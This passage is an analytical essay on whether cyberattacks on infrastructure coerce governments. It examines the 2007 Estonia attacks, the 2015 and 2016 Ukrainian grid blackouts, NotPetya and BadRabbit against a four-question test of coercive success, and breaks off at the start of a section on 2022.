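# Cyberattacks on power grids, pipelines and other infrastructure as a means of coercion

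## What coercion by cyberattack means and how to tell whether it worked

Power grids, pipelines, waterworks, banks and telephone networks all depend on computers, and attackers can interrupt service by breaking into those computers or flooding them with traffic. States, criminal gangs and loose groups of volunteers have done so in Estonia, Iran, Ukraine, the United States and elsewhere. Often the attacker wanted something from the victim, such as a ransom or a change of policy. An attack can interrupt service without getting the attacker what it wanted, and analysts disagree about whether attackers succeed in this second sense. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some commentators thought a destructive cyber campaign could push Kyiv into concessions. Others doubted that hacking could force a government to do much, as Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) recount in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*

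### Coercion and its kinds

Coercion means getting a target to choose to do what you want by threatening or inflicting harm that it can avoid or end by complying. The idea owes most to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1966 that the power to coerce comes from the prospect of "more damage to come". Gomez's *Coercion and Cyberspace*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, starts from that phrase. A gang that locks a hospital's files and offers to sell the key is coercing the hospital, but one that destroys the files and leaves is not, because the hospital can't undo the harm by giving in.

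Compellence is coercion meant to make a target change what it is doing. In January 2009, a flood of junk traffic knocked almost 80 percent of Kyrgyzstan's internet traffic offline while the United States was trying to keep an air base there. *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study from the NATO-linked research centre StratCom COE, lists the episode as a suspected attempt to get the Kyrgyz government to close the base. Deterrence is coercion meant to keep a target from starting something. American intelligence agencies judged in 2023 that if China thought war was imminent, it would almost certainly consider cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States, partly to deter American military action.

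Successful compellence is much easier for an outside observer to see than successful deterrence. A government that yields to a compellent threat reverses itself in public, in a way that Schelling called "recognizable as submission under duress". A deterred government does nothing, so nobody can be sure it ever meant to act.

Brute force means taking or disabling something directly, so that the target's choice does not matter. The usual cyber example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and came to light in 2010. Gomez instead treats Stuxnet as coercion that failed. Adam Liff, quoted in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* (Harknett and Smeets, 2020), saw it as potentially "a useful brute force measure" and knew of no irrefutable case of a cyberattack that coerced anyone. Liff's label fits better because, by Gomez's own description,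 Stuxnet fed the plant's operators false readings so that all seemed well, and Iran could hardly give in to a threat it had not noticed. Whether Stuxnet worked should therefore be judged by the damage to the centrifuges rather than by changes in Iranian policy, which would be the measure if it were coercion.

A coercer can use punishment or denial. Punishment makes refusal painful, usually for civilians. Russia's wartime cyberattacks on Ukrainian energy utilities and public services fit that description. In *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, Wilde (2024) quotes an analyst at the security firm Mandiant who thought the attacks' purpose was to "strike fear into every Ukrainian". Denial convinces the target that its own plan will fail. The closest infrastructure example is the disruption of Viasat, a satellite communications network, early in the 2022 invasion. Russia probably hoped to hamper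 the Ukrainian military's communications. This counts as denial only if Russia wanted to convince Ukraine's leaders that they could not fight on. If it only wanted to make Ukrainian units easier to beat, the attack was brute force rather than coercion. The public evidence does not show which aim Russia had.

The harm an attacker can do depends largely on which computers the attacker reaches. Office systems handle email, payroll, billing and customer records, and a utility can lose its email for a week and still deliver electricity. Operational technology consists of the computers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves, and an intruder who controls them can stop machinery or even break it. Ransomware is malware that locks data until the victim pays. A wiper destroys data permanently, sometimes while showing a fake ransom demand, and paying will not bring the data back.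 Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, and often saying so in public. It matters for coercion because cyberattacks, as Gomez puts it, come without "a return address", and a government that does not know who is attacking may not know what would make the attacker stop.

### Four questions for every case

Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, calls the study of coercion one of the most fully developed bodies of theory in the social sciences. It has still not produced an agreed measure of success. When Bratton (2005) surveyed the field in *When Is Coercion Successful?*, he found authors making up their own definitions and then reaching contrasting verdicts on the same cases. It is safer, then, to fix the questions before looking at the answers:

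1. Was there a demand that the target could understand?
2. Did the attack do harm?
3. Did the target's behaviour change toward the demand?
4. Would it have changed anyway?

A cyberattack can be coercive even if the attacker never states a demand. Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019), in a RAND study of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, found that states often attempt cyber coercion without making clear demands and while denying responsibility. Requiring an explicit demand would therefore exclude most of the interesting cases. It is fairer to count a demand wherever the target could work out what would satisfy the attacker, from officials' statements or an existing dispute. If the target could not have worked this out, it had nothing to comply with, and the attack is better described as sabotage.

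Harm can mean a blackout, lost money or fear. Lonergan and Poznansky point out that the harm a target suffers by refusing has to outweigh whatever it gains by refusing. Few governments would give up a policy they cared about because of an hour without online banking, which is a much smaller harm than a week without heating in January.

A concession is an observable change in the target's behaviour toward what the attacker wanted. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses much the same test, looking for a "concessionary change" after each operation. Governments nearly always respond to a serious attack, for example by buying better defences, expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions. These responses are not concessions because they don't move toward what the attacker wanted, and some leave the attacker worse off.

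The hardest thing to establish is whether the target would have acted anyway. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, five years after the Stuxnet malware was discovered, but Lonergan and Poznansky report that many experts attribute the decision to Iran's wish for relief from sanctions maintained jointly by many countries. Because cyberattacks are rarely the only pressure on a government, and a government that gives in has good reason to describe the decision as its own, the answer will often be a judgement of likelihood.

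The results of cyberattacks can be compared with those of bombing. In a 1996 study of more than thirty air campaigns, cited by Wilde, the political scientist Robert Pape concluded that coercion "hardly ever succeeds by raising costs and risks to civilians". Bombing mostly made civilians angry rather than afraid, so a cyberattack that hurts the public but gains nothing is about as effective as bombing usually is.

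### The balance-of-power standard

Some scholars think concessions are the wrong measure of success. Harknett and Smeets argue that states use long campaigns of linked cyber operations to shift the distribution of power in their favour, which they call gaining strategic advantage, and that this requires no threat. In one of their illustrations, a state steals missile-defence designs from contractors in several countries and uses them to make rapid progress in its own weapons development. The state becomes stronger relative to its rivals, even though nobody has conceded anything and most of the victims may not know of the theft.

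Maschmeyer (2021) uses a related measure in *The Subversive Trilemma*. He asks whether an operation measurably contributed to a state's political goals or shifted the balance of power, by which he mainly means the distribution of material capabilities.

This standard is looser than the four questions. Harknett and Smeets admit that power is "notoriously difficult to operationalise", and over a long enough campaign almost any intrusion can pass for a contribution to power. Maschmeyer's version is stricter because he looks for effects that he can trace in particular cases. He rates the strategic utility of the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid as negligible. Both caused real disruption, but it lasted only hours.

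Damage alone is therefore weaker evidence of success than news coverage tends to suggest. A blackout that does not change the target's policy has won no concession, however many people lost power. It shifts the balance of power only if it deprives the target of something it needs and cannot soon replace, and the target's response can cancel that gain too. Estonia illustrates this well because the attackers' side had a concrete demand, that a statue be put back.

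### Estonia, 2007

The Bronze Soldier was a Soviet war memorial in the centre of Tallinn. Many Estonians associated it with occupation and deportation, while others associated it with grief and the memory of the dead. About a quarter of Estonia's population spoke Russian. In January 2007 the government announced that it would move the monument, and Russian officials objected loudly. In early April, First Deputy Prime Minister Sergei Ivanov told Russians to stop buying Estonian goods. Riots broke out when excavation began on 26 April, and one Russian citizen died. The authorities responded by speeding up the removal. *Russian Lawmakers Fuel Estonia-Russia Row* (RFE/RL, 2007) reported that the statue was re-erected in a military cemetery on 30 April.

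The main run of cyberattacks started on 27 April. They were mostly denial-of-service attacks, in which the attacker directs traffic from many computers, usually hijacked ones, at a website until it stops responding. According to NATO StratCom COE, the first attacks were crude and uncoordinated, and targeted the websites of the president, parliament, police, political parties and newspapers. A more sophisticated wave began on 4 May and also targeted the banks. It peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates the victory over Nazi Germany, and all the attacks stopped abruptly on 19 May.

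The harm was modest. The online services of the two biggest banks went down for between 45 and 90 minutes, and for a time customers could not send money abroad. That was unpleasant in a country that did nearly all its banking online, but the attackers apparently left operational technology alone. StratCom COE puts the total cost in the billions of euros, but it gives no source for the figure, which is hard to reconcile with such short outages.

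The demands came from Russian politicians, not from the people sending the traffic. A delegation from the Russian parliament, led by Nikolai Kovalyov, a former head of the FSB security service, arrived in Tallinn on 30 April. Its leaders publicly demanded the return of the monument, the resignation of the Estonian government and a criminal investigation into the "repression" of rioters, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Authorities, Media Inflame Situation in Estonia* (2007). The Russian government denied any part in the cyberattacks. Estonia's foreign minister, Urmas Paet, said that network addresses had led investigators to computers in Russian government offices, including the president's administration, but StratCom COE adds that hackers had most likely hijacked those machines too. Estonia convicted one person, a student, for an attack on a political party's website. An Estonian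 minister in May 2007 therefore knew what Russian politicians wanted but could not know whether granting it would stop the traffic.

Estonia conceded nothing. Officials cancelled their meetings with the delegation, the statue stayed in the cemetery, and the prime minister, Andrus Ansip, remained in office until 2014. The statue had been in its new place for four days when the heavier wave of attacks began, so complying would have meant publicly moving it back across Tallinn. Had Estonia conceded, it would have been hard to tell whether the cyberattacks were the reason, because Russia was also cutting rail links, citing repairs, and lengthening border checks, while activists from pro-Kremlin youth groups besieged the Estonian embassy in Moscow.

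The attacks count as failed coercion only if the attackers wanted compliance. CSIS describes them as retaliation for moving the statue, and StratCom COE thinks they were partly meant to test and show off capabilities. If either is right, we can learn little from the statue's location about whether the attackers were satisfied. They may also have hoped to warn off other countries. If so, they did not deter Lithuania, whose parliament banned Soviet symbols the next year. Attacks on Lithuanian websites followed.

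The attackers, whoever directed them, probably lost ground by the balance-of-power standard. NATO approved its first cyber defence policy in January 2008, and Estonia adopted a national cybersecurity strategy that May. Estonia also became the home of NATO's cyber defence centre, according to the trade magazine Design World. Sinisalu (2026), in *Strategic shifts in Estonia's national security architecture*, writes that Estonian planners had mostly prepared for conventional military threats before 2007, and that afterwards they also planned for cyberattacks, propaganda and economic pressure. He headed the country's Internal Security Service from 2013 to 2023, so he is not a neutral source, and he treats the riots and the cyberattacks as one shock, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the cyberattacks. Estonia's later record also suggests that the attackers lost ground. *Cyber deterrence*,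 a study of Estonian policy from the European research centre Hybrid CoE, says the country has since kept its networks free of serious harm from global cyber campaigns that hit many other states badly.

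## The attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016

The attackers in Estonia knocked websites offline but apparently did not touch operational technology. In Ukraine, hackers reached the computers that control circuit breakers and used them to cut off electricity, first in December 2015 and again a year later. These were the first publicly known blackouts caused by hacking. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and was backing separatists in the war in eastern Ukraine's Donbas region, while Ukraine was moving closer to the European Union over Russian objections. The attackers could have had many demands of Kyiv, but they never stated any.

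### The 2015 attack

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at three regional electricity distributors watched cursors move across their screens as intruders opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. The intruders changed passwords so that staff could not log back in, as Sobczak and Behr (2016) recount in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*. They also wiped computers, disabled equipment at some substations and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls, apparently to slow the repairs. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within about six hours.

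Maschmeyer gives the number affected as 230,000 people, less than 1 percent of the population. The official American account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), gives about 225,000 customers. Customers are households and businesses, so the number of people without power was probably higher. The blackout was small either way, and Maschmeyer reports that the lost electricity came to about 0.015 percent of Ukraine's daily consumption.

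*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, a 2016 E-ISAC report for the North American electricity industry, rated the attack's effect on Ukraine's power system as low, but said the affected companies probably saw it as high or critical. The hardest-hit companies ran their networks by hand for months because they could not trust their computers.

John Demers, the US assistant attorney general who announced charges against the alleged attackers in 2020, later described the harm more dramatically. He said that the two attacks had turned off the heat in midwinter and that lives "went dark and cold" (*Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*). His description fits the first attack poorly, since Sobczak and Behr report daytime temperatures above 10 °C across much of Ukraine that day. They also say that people in the affected regions were used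 to power cuts and that hospitals kept backup generators.

The attackers took about 19 months to get this far. They sent the first malicious emails to the companies in May 2014, reached the control systems five months later, and spent another 14 months learning how to operate them. Maschmeyer found that all the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months before the blackout but, luckily for the attackers, none acted on it.

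### The 2016 attack

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, when most businesses were closed and most people were asleep, malware switched off a transmission substation outside Kyiv belonging to Ukrenergo, the national grid operator. The substation supplied the capital's distribution network, so its failure could have caused further blackouts across the city. The outage came to 202.9 megawatts, and about a fifth of Kyiv's residents lost power, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024). Engineers again switched to manual control, and this time they restored all power in about 75 minutes.

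The malware used in 2016, which analysts call Industroyer or CrashOverride, opened the breakers automatically, whereas human operators had done so in 2015. Maschmeyer puts the preparation for the 2016 attack at 31 months, but he counts from the same emails of May 2014, so this includes the 19 months before the first attack. The intrusion into Ukrenergo itself began only in the summer of 2016, according to investigators cited in C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017). The second attack therefore took the group roughly one more year of work, and it caused a shorter blackout than the first.

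The attackers probably wanted to cause more than a blackout. Joe Slowik, a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, reexamined the malware and concluded that the blackout was meant as the first step of a destructive attack. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* summarises his argument. The attackers also tried to disable some of the grid's protective equipment, which could have led to physical damage when engineers restored power, and replacing the damaged equipment might have taken months. But the tool they used to do this contained coding errors, and they had broken into fewer of Ukrenergo's systems than they intended. Slowik adds that other safeguards might have prevented the damage even if the tool had worked.

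The UC Santa Cruz researchers found similar flaws when they ran the malware in a simulated grid, where it worked on some equipment and failed on the rest. An attacker can't easily test malware on somebody else's substation, so mistakes of this kind tend to show up during the attack itself. Maschmeyer treats the episode as support for his "subversive trilemma", the claim that a cyber operation can gain speed, intensity or control only by losing some of the other two.

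### What Ukraine and its partners did afterwards

Ukrainian media gave little coverage to either attack. Maschmeyer found that only a few local outlets covered the 2015 attack, none on the front page, and that the 2016 attack "barely registered", while some Western media called the 2015 blackout an act of cyberwar. An attacker who hopes angry or frightened citizens will push their government into concessions needs those citizens to know what happened, and many Ukrainians outside the affected areas may not have known.

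No public demand accompanied either blackout. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the first one almost immediately, and seven months later the Russian authorities had still not commented. The U.S. government was slower to accuse anyone in public. A deputy energy secretary told American industry executives in February 2016 that Russia was responsible, but the U.S. Department of Justice did not announce criminal charges until October 2020, against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, 2020). Maschmeyer looked for links between the blackouts and Russian diplomacy or military operations at the time and found none.

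Ukraine's foreign policy did not move toward Russia either. Moscow got Kyiv to reverse itself on Europe only once in these years, and it did so through ordinary diplomatic pressure. In November 2013 President Viktor Yanukovych pulled out of negotiations on an association agreement with the EU after a secret meeting with Vladimir Putin. The protests that followed brought down his government about three months later, and his successors returned to the agreement. It came into full force on 1 September 2017, less than nine months after the second blackout, so there is no concession to attribute to the attacks.

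Ukraine's defences improved, though unevenly. The government shared information with a team of American specialists who travelled to the country after the first attack. In January 2016 a new wave of malicious emails reached Ukrainian energy companies, which were by then on their guard, and no blackout followed that winter. Maschmeyer credits Ukrenergo's quick recovery in December 2016 to lessons from the year before. Older equipment also helped, because staff could still operate it by hand.

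U.S. officials used the Ukrainian case to advise American utilities. CISA's account ends with recommendations to isolate control systems from the internet, restrict remote access, and plan how to run or safely shut down equipment while an intruder is still inside. The Department of Homeland Security also briefed infrastructure companies, as Atienza (2016) noted in *DHS Warning about Ukrainian Electric Grid Attack*. Sobczak and Behr found that the department had sent conflicting messages about the danger and that the government had responded slowly. They also reported a worry that federal security guidelines covered the high-voltage interstate grid but did not guarantee the security of local distributors, the kind of company attacked in 2015.

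The UC Santa Cruz team made its simulated grid freely available so that other researchers could study the malware. The attackers gave defenders a chance to learn from these tools by using them in public. It is hard to say how much this hurt Russia, because utilities do not always follow good security advice.

### Revenge, signal, test or psychological pressure

Crimea lost power a month before the first cyberattack on Ukraine's grid. On 20 and 22 November 2015, unidentified saboteurs blew up pylons in southern Ukraine that carried most of the peninsula's electricity. Almost 2 million people lost power, according to DW's *Power lines to Crimea 'blown up'* (2015). Putin claimed that the explosions could not have happened without Kyiv's tacit consent. On 22 December he publicly praised Russia's electricity workers for keeping the lights on in Crimea. The cyberattack cut power in western Ukraine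 the next day, and many observers concluded that Russia was retaliating for the sabotage.

Maschmeyer calls revenge for the sabotage of Crimea's pylons a plausible but unproven motive. American prosecutors' account is compatible with it, since they date the hackers' conspiracy from around November 2015, the month of the sabotage, and describe its purpose as helping Russia to "undermine, retaliate against, or otherwise destabilize" its targets. But that phrase covers operations against several countries and does not mention the pylons. The hackers had also been working their way into the Ukrainian distributors since May 2014, a year and a half before the sabotage. The sabotage therefore cannot be why they sought access, though it may have determined when they used it. It also does little to explain the second attack a year later.

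An attack made in revenge can also be meant to deter the target from repeating the provocation. If this one was, it had little visible effect. On 31 December, eight days after the cyberattack, The Moscow Times (2015) reported a Crimean official's complaint that Ukraine had cut off the peninsula's power again.

Other analysts see the attacks as a signal to Kyiv or to NATO. Park and Walstrom (2017), in *Cyberattack on Critical Infrastructure*, argue that the attacks were part of a campaign to destabilise Ukraine as it leaned toward the EU and NATO, and that they let Russian hackers show their abilities on a country that could not reply in kind. Vlad Styran, a Ukrainian security specialist, suggested that the 2015 attack was a warning shot. The heaviest losses fell on the pro-Western west of the country, which is consistent with this view. But the attackers may have picked the three power companies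 they hit because it was technically convenient. The E-ISAC report notes that all three had unusually automated networks in which an intruder could open many breakers remotely, but it leaves open why they were chosen.

Park and Walstrom also propose the narrower aim of deterring investment in shale gas around Ivano-Frankivsk. But by their own account, Chevron had already frozen its work on the gas field there when the war began, so there was little investment left to deter.

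The evidence for a weapons test is better. Styran thought the first attack might have been "just field testing of the tools and the tactics", because an attacker who wanted to do harm would have chosen completely different targets. The intruders tried different ways of prolonging the blackout at different companies, which looks like experimenting. Some researchers who investigated the 2016 attack also called it "training". Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* describes the 2016 malware as a framework that its makers could use against power grids in other countries, which is more than an attack on a single substation near Kyiv required. A version used against Ukraine in 2022 no longer had the 2016 version's bugs.

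Slowik's findings slightly weaken the case that the attack was a test, because attackers who only wanted to know whether they could open breakers had no need to risk months of damage to the capital's power supply. It could still have been a test, though, since one way to test a destructive weapon is to try to destroy something with it.

The least supported explanation is psychological pressure. A Ukrainian government adviser told Maschmeyer that the 2016 attack, which came days before Christmas, was probably meant to cause distress. Alvaro Cardenas, the professor who advised the students behind the UC Santa Cruz study, also sees it as intimidation. The attack did come during a wider series of cyberattacks. President Petro Poroshenko spoke of 6,500 in two months, and the American indictment lists the finance ministry and the treasury among the targets of that period. But most Ukrainians then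 celebrated Christmas on 7 January, and the attack came after the city had gone to bed, when a power cut was likely to frighten fewer people.

The hackers may have had more than one of these motives. Testing explains both attacks with the fewest extra assumptions, and revenge may explain the date of the first. These are only judgements of likelihood, because no public document records what the hackers' superiors told them to achieve.

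### Why an ambiguous signal coerces poorly

A Ukrainian minister who wanted to give in after the blackout, in January 2016, would not have known which concession to make. If the attack was revenge for Crimea, the obvious step was to protect the peninsula's power lines and keep it supplied with electricity. If it was about Ukraine's ties to Europe, the step was to drop the trade agreement with the EU. OSW's *Crimea is left without power* (2015), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, lists other disputes with Moscow that were open that winter, including a 3-billion-dollar loan that Ukraine refused to repay on Russia's terms, gas supplies, and the peace agreement for the Donbas. If the hackers were only testing a weapon, no concession would have helped. Some of these steps would have required major sacrifices, and nobody had promised that any of them would prevent another blackout.

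Ukrainian leaders knew in general terms what Russia wanted, but they could not tell whether giving in would stop the blackouts. Russia had opposed Ukraine's moves toward Europe for years before the first attack, and it would presumably have kept using hackers if Ukraine had given way on one point and resisted on another.

The people involved in the Crimean blackout were much clearer about what they wanted. Activists blockading the peninsula, including leaders of the Crimean Tatar minority, did not admit to blowing up the pylons, but they said they would block repairs until Russia freed political prisoners. They also demanded access for Ukrainian media and an end to the ban on Tatar leaders returning home (Sambros, 2015, *Crimea Struggles With Ukraine's New Energy "War"*). On 24 November, Russia's energy minister said that Moscow might withhold coal from Ukraine because of the power cut, and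 the Russian press soon reported that deliveries had stopped.

The purpose of the coal threat was clear in Kyiv, which could comply by restoring electricity to Crimea. Repairs to one line started the same day, after the president and prime minister had met the Tatar leaders, and Crimea had part of its supply back within about two weeks. The threat may not have been decisive, since the Ukrainian government had never wanted a long blockade and depended on Russian energy in other ways.

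Staying silent had advantages for whoever ordered the cyberattacks. It made retaliation harder to justify, and the United States did not bring charges until nearly five years after the first attack. Silence also let Ukraine choose the interpretation that suited it best. Officials in Kyiv and Washington could treat the blackouts as a security problem and respond by protecting substations better, which they wanted to do anyway.

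## NotPetya, 2017

Six months after the second blackout, the same GRU hackers, whom security researchers call Sandworm, did far more damage by attacking mainly office computers. On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, malware called NotPetya began destroying data across Ukraine and quickly spread to companies around the world. The White House later called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". If economic damage from a cyberattack could push Ukraine toward Russia, NotPetya was more likely to do so than either blackout.

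### How the malware spread

The attack began with M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for accounting and tax reporting. About 80 percent of the country's businesses and state institutions used it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Money is not always the answer* (2017), and its maker told reporters that it was installed on a million machines. Sandworm broke into the company's update server and hid the malware in an ordinary update, which customers' computers installed automatically. The malware then copied itself from machine to machine without human help. Many multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their global networks, so the malware soon spread abroad.

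In Ukraine, NotPetya disrupted banks, airports, the Kyiv metro and the radiation monitors at Chernobyl. A central bank official said it had affected a third of the country's banks, according to an Associated Press report carried by UNIAN. A government adviser told Maschmeyer that the malware reached organisations in 65 countries, but about three quarters of the infected computers were in Ukraine.

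NotPetya also infected Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft. Moscow cited the Russian infections when it denied responsibility (Fortune, 2018). This is a weak defence, because the attackers probably did not intend the malware to spread so far. Investigators at the security firm ESET, whom Maschmeyer quotes, concluded that the attackers had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities".

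Infected computers displayed a ransom note asking for bitcoin, but NotPetya was a wiper, and nobody had a key that could restore the data. Maschmeyer writes that the payment address did not exist. That seems to be wrong, since *NotPetya (2017)*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), says the attackers had collected about $10,000 by 4 July. Paying could not recover the data, so if NotPetya was coercion at all, the threat was another attack, and the attackers wanted something other than the ransom.

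### What it cost

Most of the damage figures are rough. Maschmeyer's estimate that NotPetya disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine comes from one anonymous security expert, who based it on what he saw while helping several large companies recover. Ukrainian officials estimated that the malware hit one in ten computers in companies and state offices.

Maschmeyer also writes that the attack cut Ukraine's GDP by about 0.5 percent in 2017. He took this number from the Ukrainian news site Hromadske, which published it eleven days after the attack. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces it further back, to an Associated Press article that is no longer available. In that article, Ukraine's finance minister, Oleksandr Danyliuk, gave a range with 0.5 percent at the top. The government had not yet published a full assessment of the damage, so the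 figure is best read as an early guess at the worst case. Ukraine's economy was worth a little over $100 billion that year, so a 0.5 percent loss would be about half a billion dollars.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide damage is $10 billion, but the American government said only "billions". Two other estimates are much lower: The Moscow Times gave $900 million in February 2018, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy gives $1.2 billion in *Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected hackers launch NotPetya malware attack*. Both are certainly too low, because eight large companies alone reported losses of $1.8 billion. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) collected those reports from company filings and the press in *Pirates without Borders*. The drug maker Merck lost the most, about $670 million, and for a time could not fill orders for some vaccines.

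The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million. It had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. Staff handled most shipments by hand in the meantime, and the volume of cargo fell by only about 20 percent. At Maersk's terminals in the port of New York and New Jersey, the computers, phones and gates stopped working, and employees switched to paper.

Crosignani and his colleagues at the US Federal Reserve mainly studied the customers of companies like Maersk. They compared 233 such customers with firms of similar size in the same industry and country whose suppliers had escaped the attack. Relative to assets, the affected customers' operating profits fell by about a quarter of what a typical firm earns. The researchers put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies lost. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most, while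 those with five or more suppliers in the relevant industry saw no drop in profits.

The two sums total about $9 billion and leave out Ukrainian and Russian firms, hospitals, government agencies and all unlisted companies. The $10 billion figure is therefore plausible if it includes customers' lost profits, but direct losses were probably much smaller.

If these estimates are even roughly right, foreign companies lost several times as much as Ukraine did. Those companies had no say over Ukrainian policy, so the attack was an inefficient way to put pressure on Kyiv.

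### Ukraine kept its course

As with the blackouts, nobody stated a demand. Maschmeyer looked for a connection to disputes of the time, such as President Poroshenko's ban on several Russian websites in May 2017 and a new ceasefire agreement on 24 June, and found none. Ukrainian media had mostly ignored the blackouts but covered NotPetya prominently, so a lack of publicity doesn't explain why the attack failed to sway the government.

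The association agreement with the EU came into full force nine weeks later. That alone proves little, because Ukraine had signed the agreement in 2014 and abandoning it at the last moment would have been a major reversal. The longer record is better evidence. In *Cyber, MacGyver, and the Limits of Covert Power*, a review of Maschmeyer's later book on subversion, Martin (2024) notes that Ukrainians' trust in their government rose between 2013 and 2022 and that two successive presidents moved the country further from Moscow. Martin used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

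### Sanctions and indictments

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia, but Britain and the United States did not do so officially until 15 February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Australia joined them. The White House called NotPetya part of the Kremlin's "ongoing effort to destabilize Ukraine" and promised "international consequences".

A month later Washington imposed sanctions on five Russian organisations and 19 people. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* lists NotPetya among several reasons, including election interference and intrusions into American infrastructure. The United States had already sanctioned the GRU and several of its leaders in 2016, so the new measures changed little for them.

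The EU followed on 30 July 2020 with its first sanctions for cyberattacks, imposing travel bans and asset freezes over NotPetya and other operations. The targets included four Russians and a GRU unit, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Intelligence Hit In First Ever EU Sanctions Against Cyberattacks* (2020). The American indictment that October, which also covers the blackouts, accuses four of the six GRU officers of developing parts of NotPetya. It includes the harm to a Pennsylvania hospital network that lost critical systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week. All six men lived in Russia, so a trial was unlikely.

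The sanctions and charges, which Maschmeyer considers significant setbacks that the attackers had not foreseen, look more modest than that. The EU sanctions and the indictment came three years after the attack. There is also little sign that the American sanctions changed the group's behaviour, since the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that it went on to deface websites across Georgia in 2019.

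### A warning to foreign companies?

One popular interpretation is that NotPetya was a message to businesses that "if you do business in Ukraine, bad things are going to happen to you." Maschmeyer, who quotes this view, calls it plausible but sees little tangible evidence for it.

This interpretation has some merit. By using a program for filing Ukrainian taxes, the attackers reached precisely the companies that had operations in Ukraine. It also implies a demand that those companies could have met, which was to leave the country. The pressure could have worked even if the victims didn't know who attacked them, since a manager might still decide that Ukraine was a dangerous place to keep computers.

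But an attacker who wanted to frighten foreign investors had little reason to disguise the attack as ordinary extortion, which can happen to a company anywhere. The malware also hit Rosneft, which Moscow had no wish to punish. CCDCOE's account suggests that the attackers meant it to spread only within organisations' networks, and that it went worldwide because multinationals' networks crossed borders. If so, the attackers did not intend much of the damage that has been read as a message to international business.

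Nobody seems to have published evidence that a company left Ukraine because of NotPetya, though a firm that quietly dropped a plan to invest there would leave little trace. The known responses suggest that companies stayed. Maersk expanded its IT department, hiring 26 people a week and planning to have at least 4,500 IT staff within 18 months. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems. A company could therefore limit its exposure by separating its networks, which is usually much cheaper than giving up a market.

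Crosignani and colleagues found that affected customers became more likely to drop the supplier that NotPetya had hit and to find new ones in the same industry. These businesses broke off relationships with the victims rather than with Ukraine, which hurt companies such as Maersk and gave Russia no obvious benefit.

### A shift in power that gained Russia nothing

Maschmeyer concludes that NotPetya shifted the balance of power in Russia's favour but did not measurably contribute to Russia's goals. He counts the lost GDP as a shift in power because it left Ukraine with fewer resources, but it did not turn the country away from the EU. He attributes the scale of the damage to the attackers' loss of control, in line with his subversive trilemma.

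The claim of a shift in power is the more doubtful half of this verdict. It rests on the figure of 0.5 percent, which was the upper end of a hurried estimate, and it leaves out whatever Rosneft and other Russian firms lost. Most of the damage was also temporary. Maersk's ten-day recovery suggests that even badly hit organisations could replace what they needed fairly soon. A one-time loss of this size does not leave a country much weaker a year later. Martin reports from Maschmeyer's book that saboteurs with very basic equipment destroyed a Ukrainian ammunition depot in 2017, with a much greater impact than any cyber operation of the period.

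### BadRabbit

On 24 October 2017 Sandworm tried again with BadRabbit, which used much of NotPetya's code. The group seems to have wanted more control this time. BadRabbit encrypted data in a way its makers could reverse, and most victims caught it by clicking on a fake software update on a hacked website. Maschmeyer says that it did not spread by itself, although the title of Trend Micro's *Bad Rabbit Ransomware Spreads via Network* (2017) contradicts him. BadRabbit took about twelve months to develop, twice as long as NotPetya.

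BadRabbit hit only about 200 targets, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Bad Rabbit, Brother of [Ex]Petr* (2017). It disrupted the Kyiv metro's payment system and delayed flights at Odesa's airport. About 65 percent of the victims were in Russia, including the central bank and two media outlets. Maschmeyer thinks the infections outside Ukraine's infrastructure may have been a decoy, because the hackers had already broken into their Ukrainian infrastructure targets by another route.

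BadRabbit had no visible political effect, and Ukraine's own cyber police attributed it to criminals. The British government blamed the GRU a year later, in *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*. A government that mistakes an attack for ordinary crime has no reason to ask what Moscow wants, so BadRabbit was even less suited to coercion than NotPetya. Its smaller scale may have spared Russia some of the foreign anger that NotPetya caused, but it also meant that few people in Ukraine noticed the attack.

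Maschmeyer wrote in 2021 that Sandworm had since given up disruptive attacks on Ukraine and gone back to spying. The pause ended with the invasion of 2022, when the group tried to cut off Ukraine's electricity again.

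## Cyberattacks and missile strikes on Ukraine's energy system since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022, gave Sandworm more reason to attack Ukrainian infrastructure and less time to prepare. That October, the Russian military also started firing missiles and drones at power stations, substations and heating plants. Because Russia has used both malware and explosives against the same energy system in the same war, the two are easier to compare than they would be if used against different countries.

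### The first months of the invasion

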